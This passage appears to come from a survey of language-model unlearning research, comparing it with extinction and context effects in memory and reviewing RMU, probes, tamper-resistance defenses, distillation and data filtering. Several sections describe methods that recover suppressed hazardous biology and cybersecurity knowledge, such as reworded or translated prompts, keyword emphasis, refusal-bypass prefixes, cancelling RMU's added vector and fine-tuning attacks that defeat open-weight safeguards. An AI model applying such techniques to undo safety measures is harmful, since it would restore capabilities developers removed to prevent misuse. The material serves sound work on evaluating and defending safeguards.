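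Later experiments suggest that context dependence doesn't require inhibition. Whatever an animal learns second about a signal tends to become tied to the context, even if it is another positive association. This second memory also seems to survive a change of place. Gámez, Rojas-Iturria and Bernal-Gamboa (2025), in *The impact of an extinction reminder on AAB renewal*, found less renewal among college students when a stimulus that had accompanied extinction was also present in the new context.

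### Recall on land and under water

Context also affects what people recall when no extinction has taken place. In the best-known experiment, Godden and Baddeley (1975), in *Context-Dependent Memory in Two Natural Environments*, played lists of 36 words to 16 divers, either on the shore or about 20 feet under water. Four minutes after hearing a list, the divers wrote down the words they remembered. Each diver took part in all four conditions, with these average results:

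| Learned | Recalled on land | Recalled under water |
|---|---|---|
| On land | 13.5 | 8.6 |
| Under water | 8.4 | 11.4 |

Divers recalled nearly 50% more words when they learned and recalled them in the same place. To check whether the disruption of moving between places was responsible, Godden and Baddeley had other divers learn and recall words on land, with or without a short dive in between, and found that the dive made no difference to recall.

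*The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory* (Murre, 2021) repeated the main experiment with 16 divers in a heated swimming pool and found no advantage for recalling words in the place where they were learned. Words learned under water were easier to recall on land. The conditions differed from the original. The pool was only 1.8 metres deep, the divers completed all four conditions in about an hour and a half instead of over four days, and a television crew was filming. In an *Addendum to* the study (2022), Murre corrected the statistical analysis. The combination of learning and recall places then had a significant effect, but not in the pattern that Godden and Baddeley found.

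The original effect was probably unusually large. Murre calculates that it was at least 2.7 standard deviations, whereas the typical effect of surroundings on recall is about 0.25. In *Context-dependent memory effects in two immersive virtual reality environments*, Shin, Masís-Obando and colleagues found better recall in matching surroundings but described the effect as difficult to reproduce in the laboratory. Cues connected to the material can improve recall far more. In Tulving and Pearlstone's study, category names more than doubled recall of one list.

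### From boxes to prompts

A language model learns most of its facts in pretraining, from many different wordings. Unlearning comes second and usually uses a much narrower set of texts. If what is learned second depends more on context in models too, unlearning done in one format or wording should be weaker in another.

The invented biographies fit the ABA design, with sentences as context A and questions as context B. Yoon and colleagues' result with fictional authors also fits, since the opening words of an answer often brought back an unlearned name. Bouton's account suggests that unlearning the material in many formats would help keep it from returning. Yoon and colleagues did something similar when they paraphrased the forget set, and the names became harder to recover.

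### Rephrasing, translation and worked examples

Doshi and Stickland tried three kinds of change on their unlearned models. They rephrased the multiple-choice questions, translated them out of English, or put five answered questions on another subject before them. The table gives the percentage of WMDP questions answered correctly with the original prompt, with the most effective change of prompt, and after further training on general web text:

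| Subject, model and method | Original model | After unlearning | Best change of prompt | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3 | 18.5 | 25.4 | 66.2 |
| Biology, Zephyr, RMU | 66.3 | 14.6 | 29.3 | 65.7 |
| Biology, Llama, LLMU | 71.0 | 3.0 | 37.4 | 72.7 |
| Biology, Llama, RMU | 71.0 | 10.8 | 21.3 | 72.0 |
| Cybersecurity, Zephyr, LLMU | 42.0 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 41.8 |
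| Cybersecurity, Zephyr, RMU | 42.0 | 10.6 | 24.1 | 41.1 |
| Cybersecurity, Llama, LLMU | 46.6 | 1.0 | 17.8 | 47.1 |
| Cybersecurity, Llama, RMU | 46.6 | 6.0 | 16.4 | 46.8 |

Two of these scores rose more than tenfold, but they started at 3 and 1 percent. As in the test on Wikipedia biology, the unlearned model had left most questions unanswered. By the same kind of estimate, the share of questions Llama answered rose from about 5 to about 77 percent in biology and from about 2 to 38 percent in cybersecurity. Its accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59 to 49 percent in biology and from 51 to 47 percent in cybersecurity. The new prompts therefore did more to get the model answering again than to uncover knowledge that the old prompt had missed.

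The answers still showed some knowledge, because they were correct more often than the 25 percent expected from guessing. On the biology questions it answered, Llama kept about half of the original model's above-chance accuracy. This may understate how much knowledge remained, because the most effective change was a translation, and the original model would probably also score lower on translated questions.

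In most of the other cases, the new prompts had little effect. Doshi and Stickland also report the best result from a series of prompts, which favors prompts that scored well by chance. Retraining had a clearer effect. Training on web text brought every model back to about its original score, while even the best prompt fell far short. In Bouton and King's experiment, by comparison, a change of box alone brought back all of the fear.

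### Emphasising words in the question

Larger effects come from prompts that direct the model to particular words. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, began by finding out which words in a question the original model relied on. They removed each word in turn and measured

contribution of a word = log-probability of the answer with the word − log-probability without it

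They then gave the unlearned model the same question and emphasised the words that had contributed most. The experiments covered six unlearning methods, including RMU and versions of gradient ascent and NPO, and three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. On average, emphasising these words recovered 51 percent of the forgotten answers about BBC news articles, 31 percent about the Harry Potter books and 54 percent on WMDP biology questions.

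The WMDP figure is hard to interpret because the questions are multiple choice and the researchers tried different combinations of keywords for each one. A model guessing at random among four options each time would pick the right answer at least once in three attempts in 58 percent of cases (1 − 0.75³ = 0.58). The questions about news and books are much harder to answer by guessing. Even so, the researchers recovered 34 percent of the forgotten answers about news and 15 percent of those about books just by sampling several answers, without changing the prompt.

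Zhang and colleagues argue that unlearning works by drawing the model away from the important words. On news questions, the model relied on roughly the same words as before unlearning in 70 percent of cases where it still answered correctly, and in 35 percent of cases where it had forgotten the answer. This difference alone is weak evidence of a cause, because a model that gives a different answer is likely to rely on different words.

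Differences between the methods offer some further support for the idea that unlearned models lose track of keywords. On the news questions, RMU disturbed the choice of words least, and emphasis brought back only 9.5 percent of the answers. Methods that disturbed it more generally allowed more recovery. But the books showed no such pattern, so losing track of keywords can't be the whole explanation.

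### A model that no prompt revived

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compared several attempts at recovery on one model, Yi-6B, which has about 6 billion weights. Using gradient ascent, they processed 100 unlearning requests in sequence, covering abstracts of scientific papers and computer code. The model's accuracy on this material was as follows:

| Attempt at recovery | Accuracy (%) |
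|---|---|
| Original model | 78.90 |
| Unlearned model | 0.00 |
| Storing the weights less precisely | 0.00 |
| Five examples from the forget set | 0.01 |
| Paraphrased input | 0.03 |
| A prefix designed to get round refusals | 0.03 |
| Retraining on the forget set | 78.21 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that only retraining reliably restores forgotten knowledge. But this model had lost much more than the forget set. At a slightly lower learning rate, the same procedure reduced accuracy on the retain set from 65.5 to 6.2 percent. Accuracy fell from 39.6 percent to zero on school mathematics problems, and from 73.1 to 19.6 percent on common-sense questions, about what guessing among five choices would give. Retraining on the forget set also restored most of these abilities.

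A prompt can only draw on abilities the model still has, and this model could no longer process ordinary text. Similarly, an anaesthetised rat would show no fear in either box, whatever it had learned. We can therefore infer little from this result about models that have forgotten selectively. But it shows that knowledge can survive even when every change of prompt fails to bring it back, or at least that the model can regain its old performance with much less training than it originally needed.

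It is less clear how much of the recovery was memory of the forgotten texts. Xu and colleagues also retrained the model on unrelated text. Accuracy on the forgotten material reached only 6.5 percent when the unrelated text was 30 percent of the size of the forget set, 38.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 65.7 percent when the two were equal. The unrelated text probably repaired general damage, as in Sondej and Yang's account. Much of a model's score on any abstract or program comes from its general ability to predict text, whether or not it remembers that particular text. Retraining on a tenth of the forget set was much more efficient, raising accuracy to 67.3 percent.

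### What separates the cases

The studies differ most obviously in how much of the model still worked after unlearning. Zhang and colleagues chose unlearning settings that preserved performance on other material, and Doshi and Stickland accepted only models that still scored above 50 percent on a general exam. Changing the prompt brought back at least some answers in most of these models. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, ran their comparison on a model that had collapsed.

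Zhang and colleagues saw something like the transition between these cases when they continued unlearning longer than recommended. With one version of NPO, keywords could at first easily reverse the forgetting, but the model later gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers. A low recovery rate after a change of prompt is therefore hard to interpret without also testing the model on unrelated material. Still heavier unlearning can cause damage that brief retraining doesn't repair either. When Xu and colleagues used a learning rate five times higher than in the comparison, retraining on the forget set raised accuracy only to 2.1 percent, and accuracy on the retain set was no better.

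In Doshi and Stickland's models, retraining restored far more than any prompt did, even though the models could still pass exams, so general damage doesn't explain everything. Some of the suppression must apply across all the prompt formats Doshi and Stickland tried. For instance, a paraphrase or translation of a question may produce internal states similar to those that RMU disrupts. A new prompt can avoid the suppression only if it leads to the answer through internal states that unlearning didn't disrupt.

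### The limits of the parallel

Spontaneous recovery has no direct equivalent in a stored model, because the model's weights do not change between sessions as a rat's memory does. The same prompt will produce the same probabilities a year later. The closest cases involve weights that are still changing, such as old facts that return during training on new ones, or Hinton and Plaut's fast weights, which worked like a temporary context that faded. Reinstatement is more like retraining on text that mentions the forgotten answers without linking them to the questions.

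A new box also gives a rat no information about whether the tone still predicts a shock, whereas a new prompt may contain the answer or a strong hint. This is unlikely to explain Doshi and Stickland's results, because their most effective worked examples came from subjects such as physics and law. Zhang and colleagues emphasised only words already in the question, but they needed the original model to choose those words, and knowing which part of a question matters could help even a model that has to guess. Giving the same prompts to a model that was never taught the material would measure this help. The news questions would suit this test, because the articles date from after August 2023 and Llama 2, one of the three models, came out in July 2023.

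## Methods that target a model's internal representations

RMU directly disturbs a model's internal states for every text on a topic. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method together with the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge.

### How RMU works

Text passes through a model's layers one after another. At each layer, every token has an internal state, a list of numbers that the next layer uses as its input. RMU fine-tunes the model so that these states stop carrying useful information when the text is about the forgotten topic. The procedure is as follows:

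1. The developer chooses a layer, such as the seventh in the published RMU version of Zephyr 7B.
2. The developer draws a random direction u once, before training starts, and multiplies it by a large number c. The result is the target.
3. On texts from the forget set, training moves the state at the chosen layer towards the target.
4. On texts from the retain set, training keeps the state close to what it was in the original model.

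Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write the quantity to minimise as

loss = (squared distance from the new state to c·u on the forget set) + α × (squared distance from the new state to the original state on the retain set)

where α sets how strongly the method protects other knowledge. Li and colleagues found that they needed to adjust only the chosen layer and the two before it. (They call their method CUT and compute its target from prompts that describe a novice and an expert. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) treats CUT and RMU as the same method, and later papers describe the random target.)

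In Li and colleagues' experiment, Zephyr's accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 65.5 to 29.3 percent in biology and from 42.9 to 24.9 percent in cybersecurity, close to guessing. Its score on the general MMLU exam fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent.

An RMU model responds to questions on the forgotten topics with incoherent text, rather than refusals or plausible wrong answers. When asked how a feature of ARM processors affects the development of exploits, the RMU version of Zephyr began "Some, such as as in U" and soon produced little except "The" and blank lines. Dang and colleagues explain that if every token of a text has nearly the same state at the chosen layer, the later layers can't distinguish the words that came before, so the model can't predict any next token with confidence. They also found that RMU works less well in the middle and later layers, where the original states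 can be larger than the target. Their version, Adaptive RMU, scales the target to the size of the original states.

### A learned response to a topic

Stone and Jupp studied two ways for a network to forget, random drift and shrinkage of the weights. RMU differs from drift because only its target direction is random. Training moves the model's representations of all the forget texts towards that one target, whereas drift changes each weight independently. RMU also differs from shrinkage, which would weaken everything the model knows. It differs from interference by new material too, because its loss doesn't refer to answers and so it teaches no competing ones.

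The research note *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* compares the internal states of Zephyr before and after RMU. On hazardous prompts, the states suddenly become much larger at the start of the eighth layer, just after the layer that RMU targeted. The note roughly describes RMU as adding a large "junk" vector in hazardous contexts and otherwise doing nothing. On that description, RMU is a learned response to a cue, which is the topic of the text. The nearest classic parallel is extinction as Bouton describes it, in which a second memory inhibits the first.

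Two results support this description. Deeb and Roger found that RMU did better than gradient difference when the unlearning text was related to the tested facts but didn't necessarily contain them, and they suggest that its unlearning generalizes more widely. It can also generalize too widely, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, where Zephyr's accuracy on introductory virology, which they had wanted to keep, fell from 52.4 to 22.9 percent, while its accuracy on college biology barely changed.

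The note's researchers also cancelled the added vector to estimate how much of the forgetting comes from this response. The model then wrote coherently again and regained about 71 percent of the accuracy it had lost in biology and 45 percent in cybersecurity. They suspect that some of the remaining loss is deeper, because neurons that once helped with these subjects now produce the junk vector instead, but their preliminary tests were inconclusive. Much of the remaining loss was probably recoverable too, since Deeb and Roger's retraining restored most of the accuracy the same published model had lost.

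In a comment on the note, one of RMU's developers wondered whether to call the method unlearning or a robust form of refusal. Ordinary refusal leaves the model able to write the forbidden answer if a prompt bypasses the refusal. RMU is harder to bypass because it interferes with the processing that would produce the answer, but the knowledge may still be in the weights.

### Why a probe can find nothing

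A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's internal states. Li and colleagues used probes to check whether their unlearned models still held answers that the models didn't give. At every layer, they trained a probe on half of the WMDP questions to pick the right choice out of four, then tested it on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that the method does more than hide the information superficially.

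The same paper contains evidence against that conclusion. After an unlearned model was fine-tuned on cybersecurity text, its performance on the cybersecurity questions recovered. The paper includes no comparison with a model that had never learned the subject, so new learning may have contributed. But in Deeb and Roger's test with independent facts, RMU's recovery rate was at least 88 percent, which leaves little doubt that much of the knowledge had survived.

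Probes miss this knowledge because they measure a model's activity, which depends on both the weights and the input. Suppose a later layer helps turn the name of a virus into a fact about it. After RMU, that layer receives roughly the same junk vector whatever the question was, so the fact never appears in the activity. The layer's weights haven't changed, because RMU adjusted only three earlier layers. Once retraining restores a normal input, the layer can help produce the fact again.

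In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) found that simple probes could recover nearly the original accuracy from the internal features of many unlearned networks. These networks had mostly lost the match between their features and the final step that turns features into an answer. But a probe learns from labelled examples, so it may also succeed on a network that was never taught a category, if that network's features happen to distinguish it. A probe's success is therefore evidence of memory only if the same probe does worse on a never-taught network.

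### Training against simulated relearning

Because relearning exposes what probes miss, some researchers have made resistance to relearning part of the training objective. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their method TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. They start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. At each training step, they simulate someone fine-tuning the model on hazardous material and measure how well the fine-tuned copy performs. They then adjust the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would achieve less. The objective is

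loss = λ₁ × (average safety loss after simulated fine-tuning) + λ₂ × (retain loss)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the fine-tuned copy may not be feasible. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore treat the simulated fine-tuning as a fixed shift of the weights and apply the copy's gradient to the original model.

The choice of safety loss strongly affected how long the model resisted fine-tuning. When training aimed to maximize the copy's prediction errors, the model resisted only the first few steps, and the errors soon fell again. A relearning test that stopped after those steps would have found no savings, although the model was about to learn the material quickly. The final version instead makes the copy's predictions as uncertain as possible, and they eventually stayed that way throughout the simulated fine-tuning.

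Tamirisa and colleagues tested their models against up to 26 kinds of attack and reported that the models resisted hundreds of fine-tuning steps, far more than earlier methods did. But Deeb and Roger point out that the same paper shows that TAR is vulnerable to one common type of fine-tuning. Later, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested TAR and a second defense, SEAM, and found weaknesses in such methods.

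Other defenses have also done worse when outside researchers tested them. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material. They tried many training settings and found that retraining the model on some of the targeted facts raised its accuracy on the others to the level the original model reached with the same retraining. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that developers often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, but that the best defenses hold for only several hundred when others test them. In its own comparison, which covered 21 models and nine kinds of tampering, the defenses largely failed.

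Better engineering may not close this gap. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) presents impossibility results for this kind of safeguard and suggests cryptographic or architectural approaches instead.

### Looking for a flat region

Flat-minimum methods aim for a similar result without simulating a whole course of fine-tuning. They use sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights w that minimise

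the largest value of loss(w + d), for any change d no longer than ρ

In ordinary training, SAM finds solutions that still work after a small change to the weights. In unlearning, it searches for weights from which no step of length ρ or less, in any direction, brings the knowledge back. But retraining can move the weights further than ρ, and the knowledge may still be intact just beyond that distance.

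Xiao and colleagues compared SAM with their own method on Llama 3.1 8B, using Deeb and Roger's division of the facts into T and V. SAM's reductions in recovery were slight and inconsistent, and they often came with damage to the model's other abilities. Because Xiao and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, their results may not show SAM at its best, but they suggest that a flatter region alone gives little protection.

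### Unlearning in the minor components

Xiao and colleagues found that retraining mostly reverses changes in a few dominant directions of the model's internal activity, and they based their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), on this finding. MCU removes the average state and the largest of these directions, then computes the unlearning loss from what remains.

For example, suppose a model's internal state for a text has a component of size 8 along a direction common to all biology texts and a component of size 1 along a direction specific to one virus. A loss that pushes both towards zero pushes eight times as hard on the common component. MCU removes the common component from the loss, so the loss pushes on the specific component instead.

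Xiao and colleagues combined MCU with two unlearning methods, RMU and MLP Breaking. The latter pushes the outputs of certain layers at right angles to their original values. They also tried adding CIR, Sondej and Yang's method, which removes dominant components from each weight update. The scores on V after retraining on T were as follows, with 25 as the level of guessing:

| Facts | Unlearning method | Alone | With MCU | With CIR | With CIR and MCU |
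|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 54.6 | 53.9 | 50.5 | 43.3 |
| Cybersecurity | MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 52.0 | 37.2 | 31.6 |
| Biology | RMU | 49.8 | 48.7 | 47.6 | 39.5 |
| Biology | MLP Breaking | 58.8 | 57.5 | 29.7 | 26.4 |
| Years | RMU | 64.3 | 54.9 | 37.4 | 33.7 |
| Years | MLP Breaking | 51.5 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 30.9 |

MCU lowers every score, but by only about 3 points on average when used alone. CIR alone lowers them by about 15 points, and adding MCU lowers them by another 6. Most of the resistance in the best combination therefore comes from CIR.

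Xiao and colleagues also report how much each score rises during retraining, which makes MCU look better. With MLP Breaking and CIR on the cybersecurity questions, MCU reduces this rise from 17.0 to 5.7 points. About half of the reduction comes from a higher starting score: before retraining, the model scored 25.9 with MCU and 20.2 without it.

The results can also depend heavily on how many directions MCU removes. On the biology questions, the score after retraining was 36.7 when MCU removed two directions and 24.3 when it removed four. The score without MCU was 29.7, so a poor choice can make the model easier to restore. The cybersecurity scores varied much less.

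The resistant models may still hold the facts. Xiao and colleagues argue that retraining on related material can't reliably rebuild the minor components, however long it lasts. These components differ from one text to the next, so the updates from different texts mostly cancel. That would explain why retraining on T recovers little of V, but it doesn't show that the facts in V are gone. Deeb and Roger warned that their test could fail if a method hid each fact separately, and MCU is designed to move the unlearning into directions that facts don't share. It may have destroyed what distinguishes one fact from another, or hidden it where training on other facts has no effect. RepNoise and TAR also looked strong in their developers' tests, so other groups need to test MCU's resistance before anyone relies on it.

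### What slow relearning can mean

Savings near zero suggest that little memory remains in a person who has simply forgotten, but in a model trained to resist relearning, they could equally mean that the facts are intact and relearning is obstructed.

Suppose a model that was never taught some facts needs 100 steps to learn them, and a model that only hides them needs 20. The savings are (100 − 20) / 100 = 0.8. If a defense makes every training step a fifth as effective, the model that hides the facts also needs 100 steps, and its savings fall to zero. A stronger defense would make the savings negative, although the facts are still in the weights. Luo and colleagues found that fine-tuning can make relearning slower than first learning even when it isn't intended to obstruct relearning.

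Deeb and Roger give this as a reason not to rely on relearning time. Feng, Xu and colleagues say in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests add substantial new information to the model, so the opposite error is also possible.

Research on human memory offers little help here, because nobody in those experiments designed the forgetting to make people do badly on the relearning test. People do learn differently depending on the test they expect, which is the closest case, but expecting a test doesn't let them make a forgotten pair of items slow to relearn. A developer can train a model to relearn slowly, and slow relearning then shows mainly that the training achieved its aim.

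### When obstruction may be enough

Developers of these defenses can reply that their goal is to prevent misuse, and that making a model hard enough to restore achieves this even if the model still holds the knowledge. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require erasure. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker with a limited budget, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning. They don't try to stop someone who could spend a large share of the original training cost, since that person could train a model without safeguards.

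Erasure would not stop a well-resourced attacker either. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, a model never trained on biology needed only about seven times as much retraining as a model that had unlearned it with RMU. An obstruction that reliably took as much retraining to overcome would protect the model about as well against this kind of attack.

A developer can't easily know that an obstruction is reliable, because an attacker who has the weights can try many kinds of training and needs only one to work. The reply is more convincing for models that a company keeps on its own servers, which is the case Li and colleagues had in mind. Users can't change the weights directly, and if the company lets them fine-tune a model, it can apply unlearning again afterwards.

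It also matters whether the attacker could get the information elsewhere. Much hazardous knowledge is in published papers, so an attacker can teach it to a model that has lost it. An attacker looking for a private person's address has no such text to train the model on. A better retraining method might recover the address if it is only obstructed, but no retraining will recover it if it is gone from the weights.

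## What evidence would show that knowledge is gone

A developer who promises that a private address is gone from a model's weights needs a way to check. Relearning tests provide good evidence when knowledge has survived, but much weaker evidence that it is gone.

### A definition nobody can measure directly

Deeb and Roger define erasure by asking what would have happened if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a second world in which it dates from 1949 and every text gives that year. Developers in both worlds train the same model and apply the same unlearning method. If the method erases the founding year, the two sets of weights differ only as two runs of the same training would differ anyway. Formally,

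I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights and U is the unlearning method. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If 1948 and 1949 are equally likely beforehand, the answer is worth one bit, and after erasure the weights contain none of it. The definition only suits answers that nobody could work out. General knowledge already rules out a founding date in the Stone Age, and unlearning doesn't have to remove that.

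Requiring that the weights no longer depend on the fact is a strict standard. Suppose the correct year is 1948, and gradient ascent makes it far less probable than 1947 or 1949. The model never gives the right year, but anyone who notices the dip in probability can infer it. If the correct year had been 1949, the dip would be at 1949, so the weights still depend on the fact.

Mutual information can't be measured on a finished model because it describes all the ways training could have gone. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) make this point about a closely related quantity in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Measuring mutual information directly would require training many models in both worlds and then searching billions of weights for any systematic difference.

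An attack can still give a lower bound. If some procedure reads the right year from the weights 90 percent of the time, the weights must contain at least

1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.53 bits

A recovery procedure that does no better than a coin toss puts a lower bound of zero on the knowledge a model retains. That bound holds for every model, and a better procedure might still recover the knowledge.

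The other way to show that a model's weights contain no information about a fact is to ensure that nothing used to produce them depended on it. No measurement is then necessary. This is the main attraction of starting again with a fresh model or filtered data.

### The missing baseline

Deeb and Roger object to relearning time as evidence because nobody knows how much time to expect. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), for example, edited different parts of a model that had memorised a secret, then trained the model on the secret again. The secret came back after one to three steps, and the paper concludes that a secret that returns in one step was never removed. But the unedited model needed two steps by the same count, and the comparison doesn't include a model that had never seen the secret. If such a model also needed two or three steps, the quick return would be very weak evidence that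 the secret had remained. The step counts therefore don't establish the paper's conclusion, though it is probably right, because a probe could still read the secret from the edited model.

A control model that never learned the fact provides a baseline if it otherwise matches the unlearned model, as Zhou's control copies did. But even with a perfect control, savings and remaining information can differ. Rosati and colleagues show this with a tiny model that has one weight, which is also its output. The weight starts at 0, and the answer to be learned is either +1 or −1. With a step size of 0.1, one training step moves the weight to +0.1 or −0.1. The model then trains on harmless examples whose correct output is 0, and each step shrinks the weight by a tenth. After 50 steps, the weight is about +0.0005 or −0.0005.

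The sign of the weight still gives the answer with certainty, so the model still holds the whole bit of information, although rounding the weight to two decimal places would erase it. But retraining takes 22 steps to bring the output within 0.1 of the answer, the same number as for a weight that starts at exactly 0, so savings are zero. This is the simplest form of Stone and Jupp's shrinkage.

Rosati and colleagues also construct the opposite case, in which a model has no information about the answers but learns them all in one step because its input already contains the right pattern. A never-taught control model also needs only one step, so comparing the two keeps researchers from mistaking easy learning for memory. Such a control can't guarantee, however, that they will notice a faint memory.

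### Starting again with a fresh model

Lee and colleagues trained two models, one bilingual and one starting from random weights, to imitate an English-only model. The bilingual model still relearned Korean quickly, but the other did not. This suggests that developers could train a new model from random weights to imitate an unlearned model, then discard the old weights. Training one model to reproduce another's output probabilities is called distillation, and companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper models.

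In the original experiment, the model being imitated had never learned Korean. A developer with such a model would not need unlearning, so Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure with ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They produced these teachers with gradient difference, RMU and maximum entropy, which makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. Maximum entropy raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4 and left the loss on English almost unchanged. In arithmetic, it reduced accuracy on multiplication and division from 87 to 1.3 percent, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88 to 80 percent.

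The researchers retrained teachers and students for up to 500 steps at ten learning rates, and at each point recorded the best result an attacker could have obtained. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The weakest result was for RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher had kept 6.8 percent accuracy on the operations it was meant to forget and only 62 percent on the others.

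A fresh student has no old weights to recover from, so it can learn about the forgotten material only from the teacher's predictions or the texts used for distillation. If the teacher's predictions contain a telltale dip at 1948, the student may copy it, so distillation doesn't guarantee that no information remains. But it does remove any information in the teacher's weights that isn't reflected in its predictions.

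### Shrinking, noise and repair

Training a student from scratch took as many steps as the original pretraining. To reduce this cost, Lee and colleagues developed a method called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

They then repair the damaged model by distilling the unlearned model into it. Setting α = 0 leaves the weights unchanged, and setting α = β = 1 replaces them with a new random initialisation. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, every weight shrinks to 40 percent of its value and gains noise at 6 percent of the scale used to initialise a new model.

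The first term is the decay that Stone and Jupp studied, and the second resembles their random drift. Shrinkage alone destroyed nothing in their linear network. But UNDO's resistance depended much more on α than on the amount of noise, and shrinking without noise could also work. The repair probably explains the difference, because it rebuilds what the model needs to reproduce its teacher's behavior, and the teacher doesn't display Korean. Luo and colleagues' networks probably lost their unused rules under weight decay in the same way.

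At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one trained on filtered data, and used 60 to 80 percent of the computation. It needed labels for 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it. With α = 0.6, the repair used about 35 percent of the pretraining text in the language experiment and 20 percent in the arithmetic experiment.

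These results come from models with 100 and 300 million weights. The method did less well on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, when the target was the hazardous knowledge in WMDP. Lee and colleagues had only enough computing power to repair the model with 300 million tokens, or 0.015 percent of its original training text, so they used a mild setting, α = 0.25 without noise. Relearning slowed, but the score on the general MMLU exam fell by about 5 points, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Stronger settings left the model much worse after repair, with MMLU scores of 37 percent at α = 0.35 and 25 percent, the level of guessing, at α = 0.6. Lee and colleagues expect a company with more computing power to avoid this damage, which seems plausible but has not been shown.

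### Models that never saw the material

Developers who filter hazardous material out of the training data can deploy the kind of model that unlearning studies use as a control, one that never learned the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist of hazardous biology, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. They trained an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered data.

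The researchers also had to correct the test, because always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the WMDP biology questions. They removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a second version that scored each answer without showing the model the other choices, and on that version the filtered models performed at chance.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. The difference was even clearer after retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid circuit breaking (a method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text) but did not restore the missing biology in the filtered models. Such articles contain little hazardous biology, so most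 of the knowledge that returned in the circuit-broken models must already have been there.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not very much, since someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

A model that lacks a piece of knowledge may still be able to use it when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard without a specific scientific abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defense they tested withstood retraining combined with a prompt that contained the answer. A model without hazardous knowledge may therefore still be dangerous if it can explain and apply a hazardous paper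 it is given.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also found that filtered models were harder to restore than models unlearned with RMU. At 1.8 billion weights, a model needed 13 times as much retraining as the RMU model when the filter had removed only medical tokens from its training data, but only 1.5 times as much when the filter had removed whole documents.

### Slow relearning without erasure

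Rosati and colleagues argue that much of the resistance O'Brien and colleagues found comes from how the models' weights happen to be arranged. A language model's attention layers decide which earlier tokens to use by multiplying numbers called queries by others called keys. Multiplying all the query weights by 8 and dividing all the key weights by 8 leaves every product unchanged, so the model gives the same answers as before. Gradient descent, however, now moves the two sets of weights at different speeds. Rosati and colleagues rescaled two of the original models in this way and trained them for 293 steps on WMDP biology questions, with these accuracies:

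| Model | Questions used in training (%) | Held-out questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original scale | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered, original scale | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, queries × 8 | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, queries ÷ 24 | 61.5 | 42.7 |

Rescaling helped the filtered model catch up on the training questions, and it made the unfiltered model look as resistant as the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own, which goes further than the table supports. A fair comparison would give each model the scale at which it learns fastest. Even without rescaling, the unfiltered model was still 6 points ahead of the rescaled filtered model on held-out questions, though with three runs per model that lead could be chance. The runs were also far shorter than the original 10,000 steps. But the experiment does show that the speed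 of relearning can change a great deal while the model's knowledge stays the same.

The same can happen after unlearning. Rosati and colleagues taught a small model, BERT-Tiny, a classification task and then suppressed it. The model needed about 252 steps to relearn the task, while a model that had never been trained on it needed 75, so relearning showed no savings. But rescaling one of the suppressed copies cut its relearning from 280 steps to 25. The slow relearning is therefore not evidence of erasure, though the speedup doesn't prove that the copy remembered anything, because rescaling might also speed up the never-taught model.

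An even larger slowdown appears in work by Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*. They filtered medical documents out of a training set and, after every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, added one step of gradient ascent on some of the documents they had removed. They then counted how much medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1 billion weights, a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, and the model that had also been pushed away from medicine needed 2.09 million. Ebbinghaus's formula gives

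savings = (0.10 − 2.09) / 0.10 = −19.9

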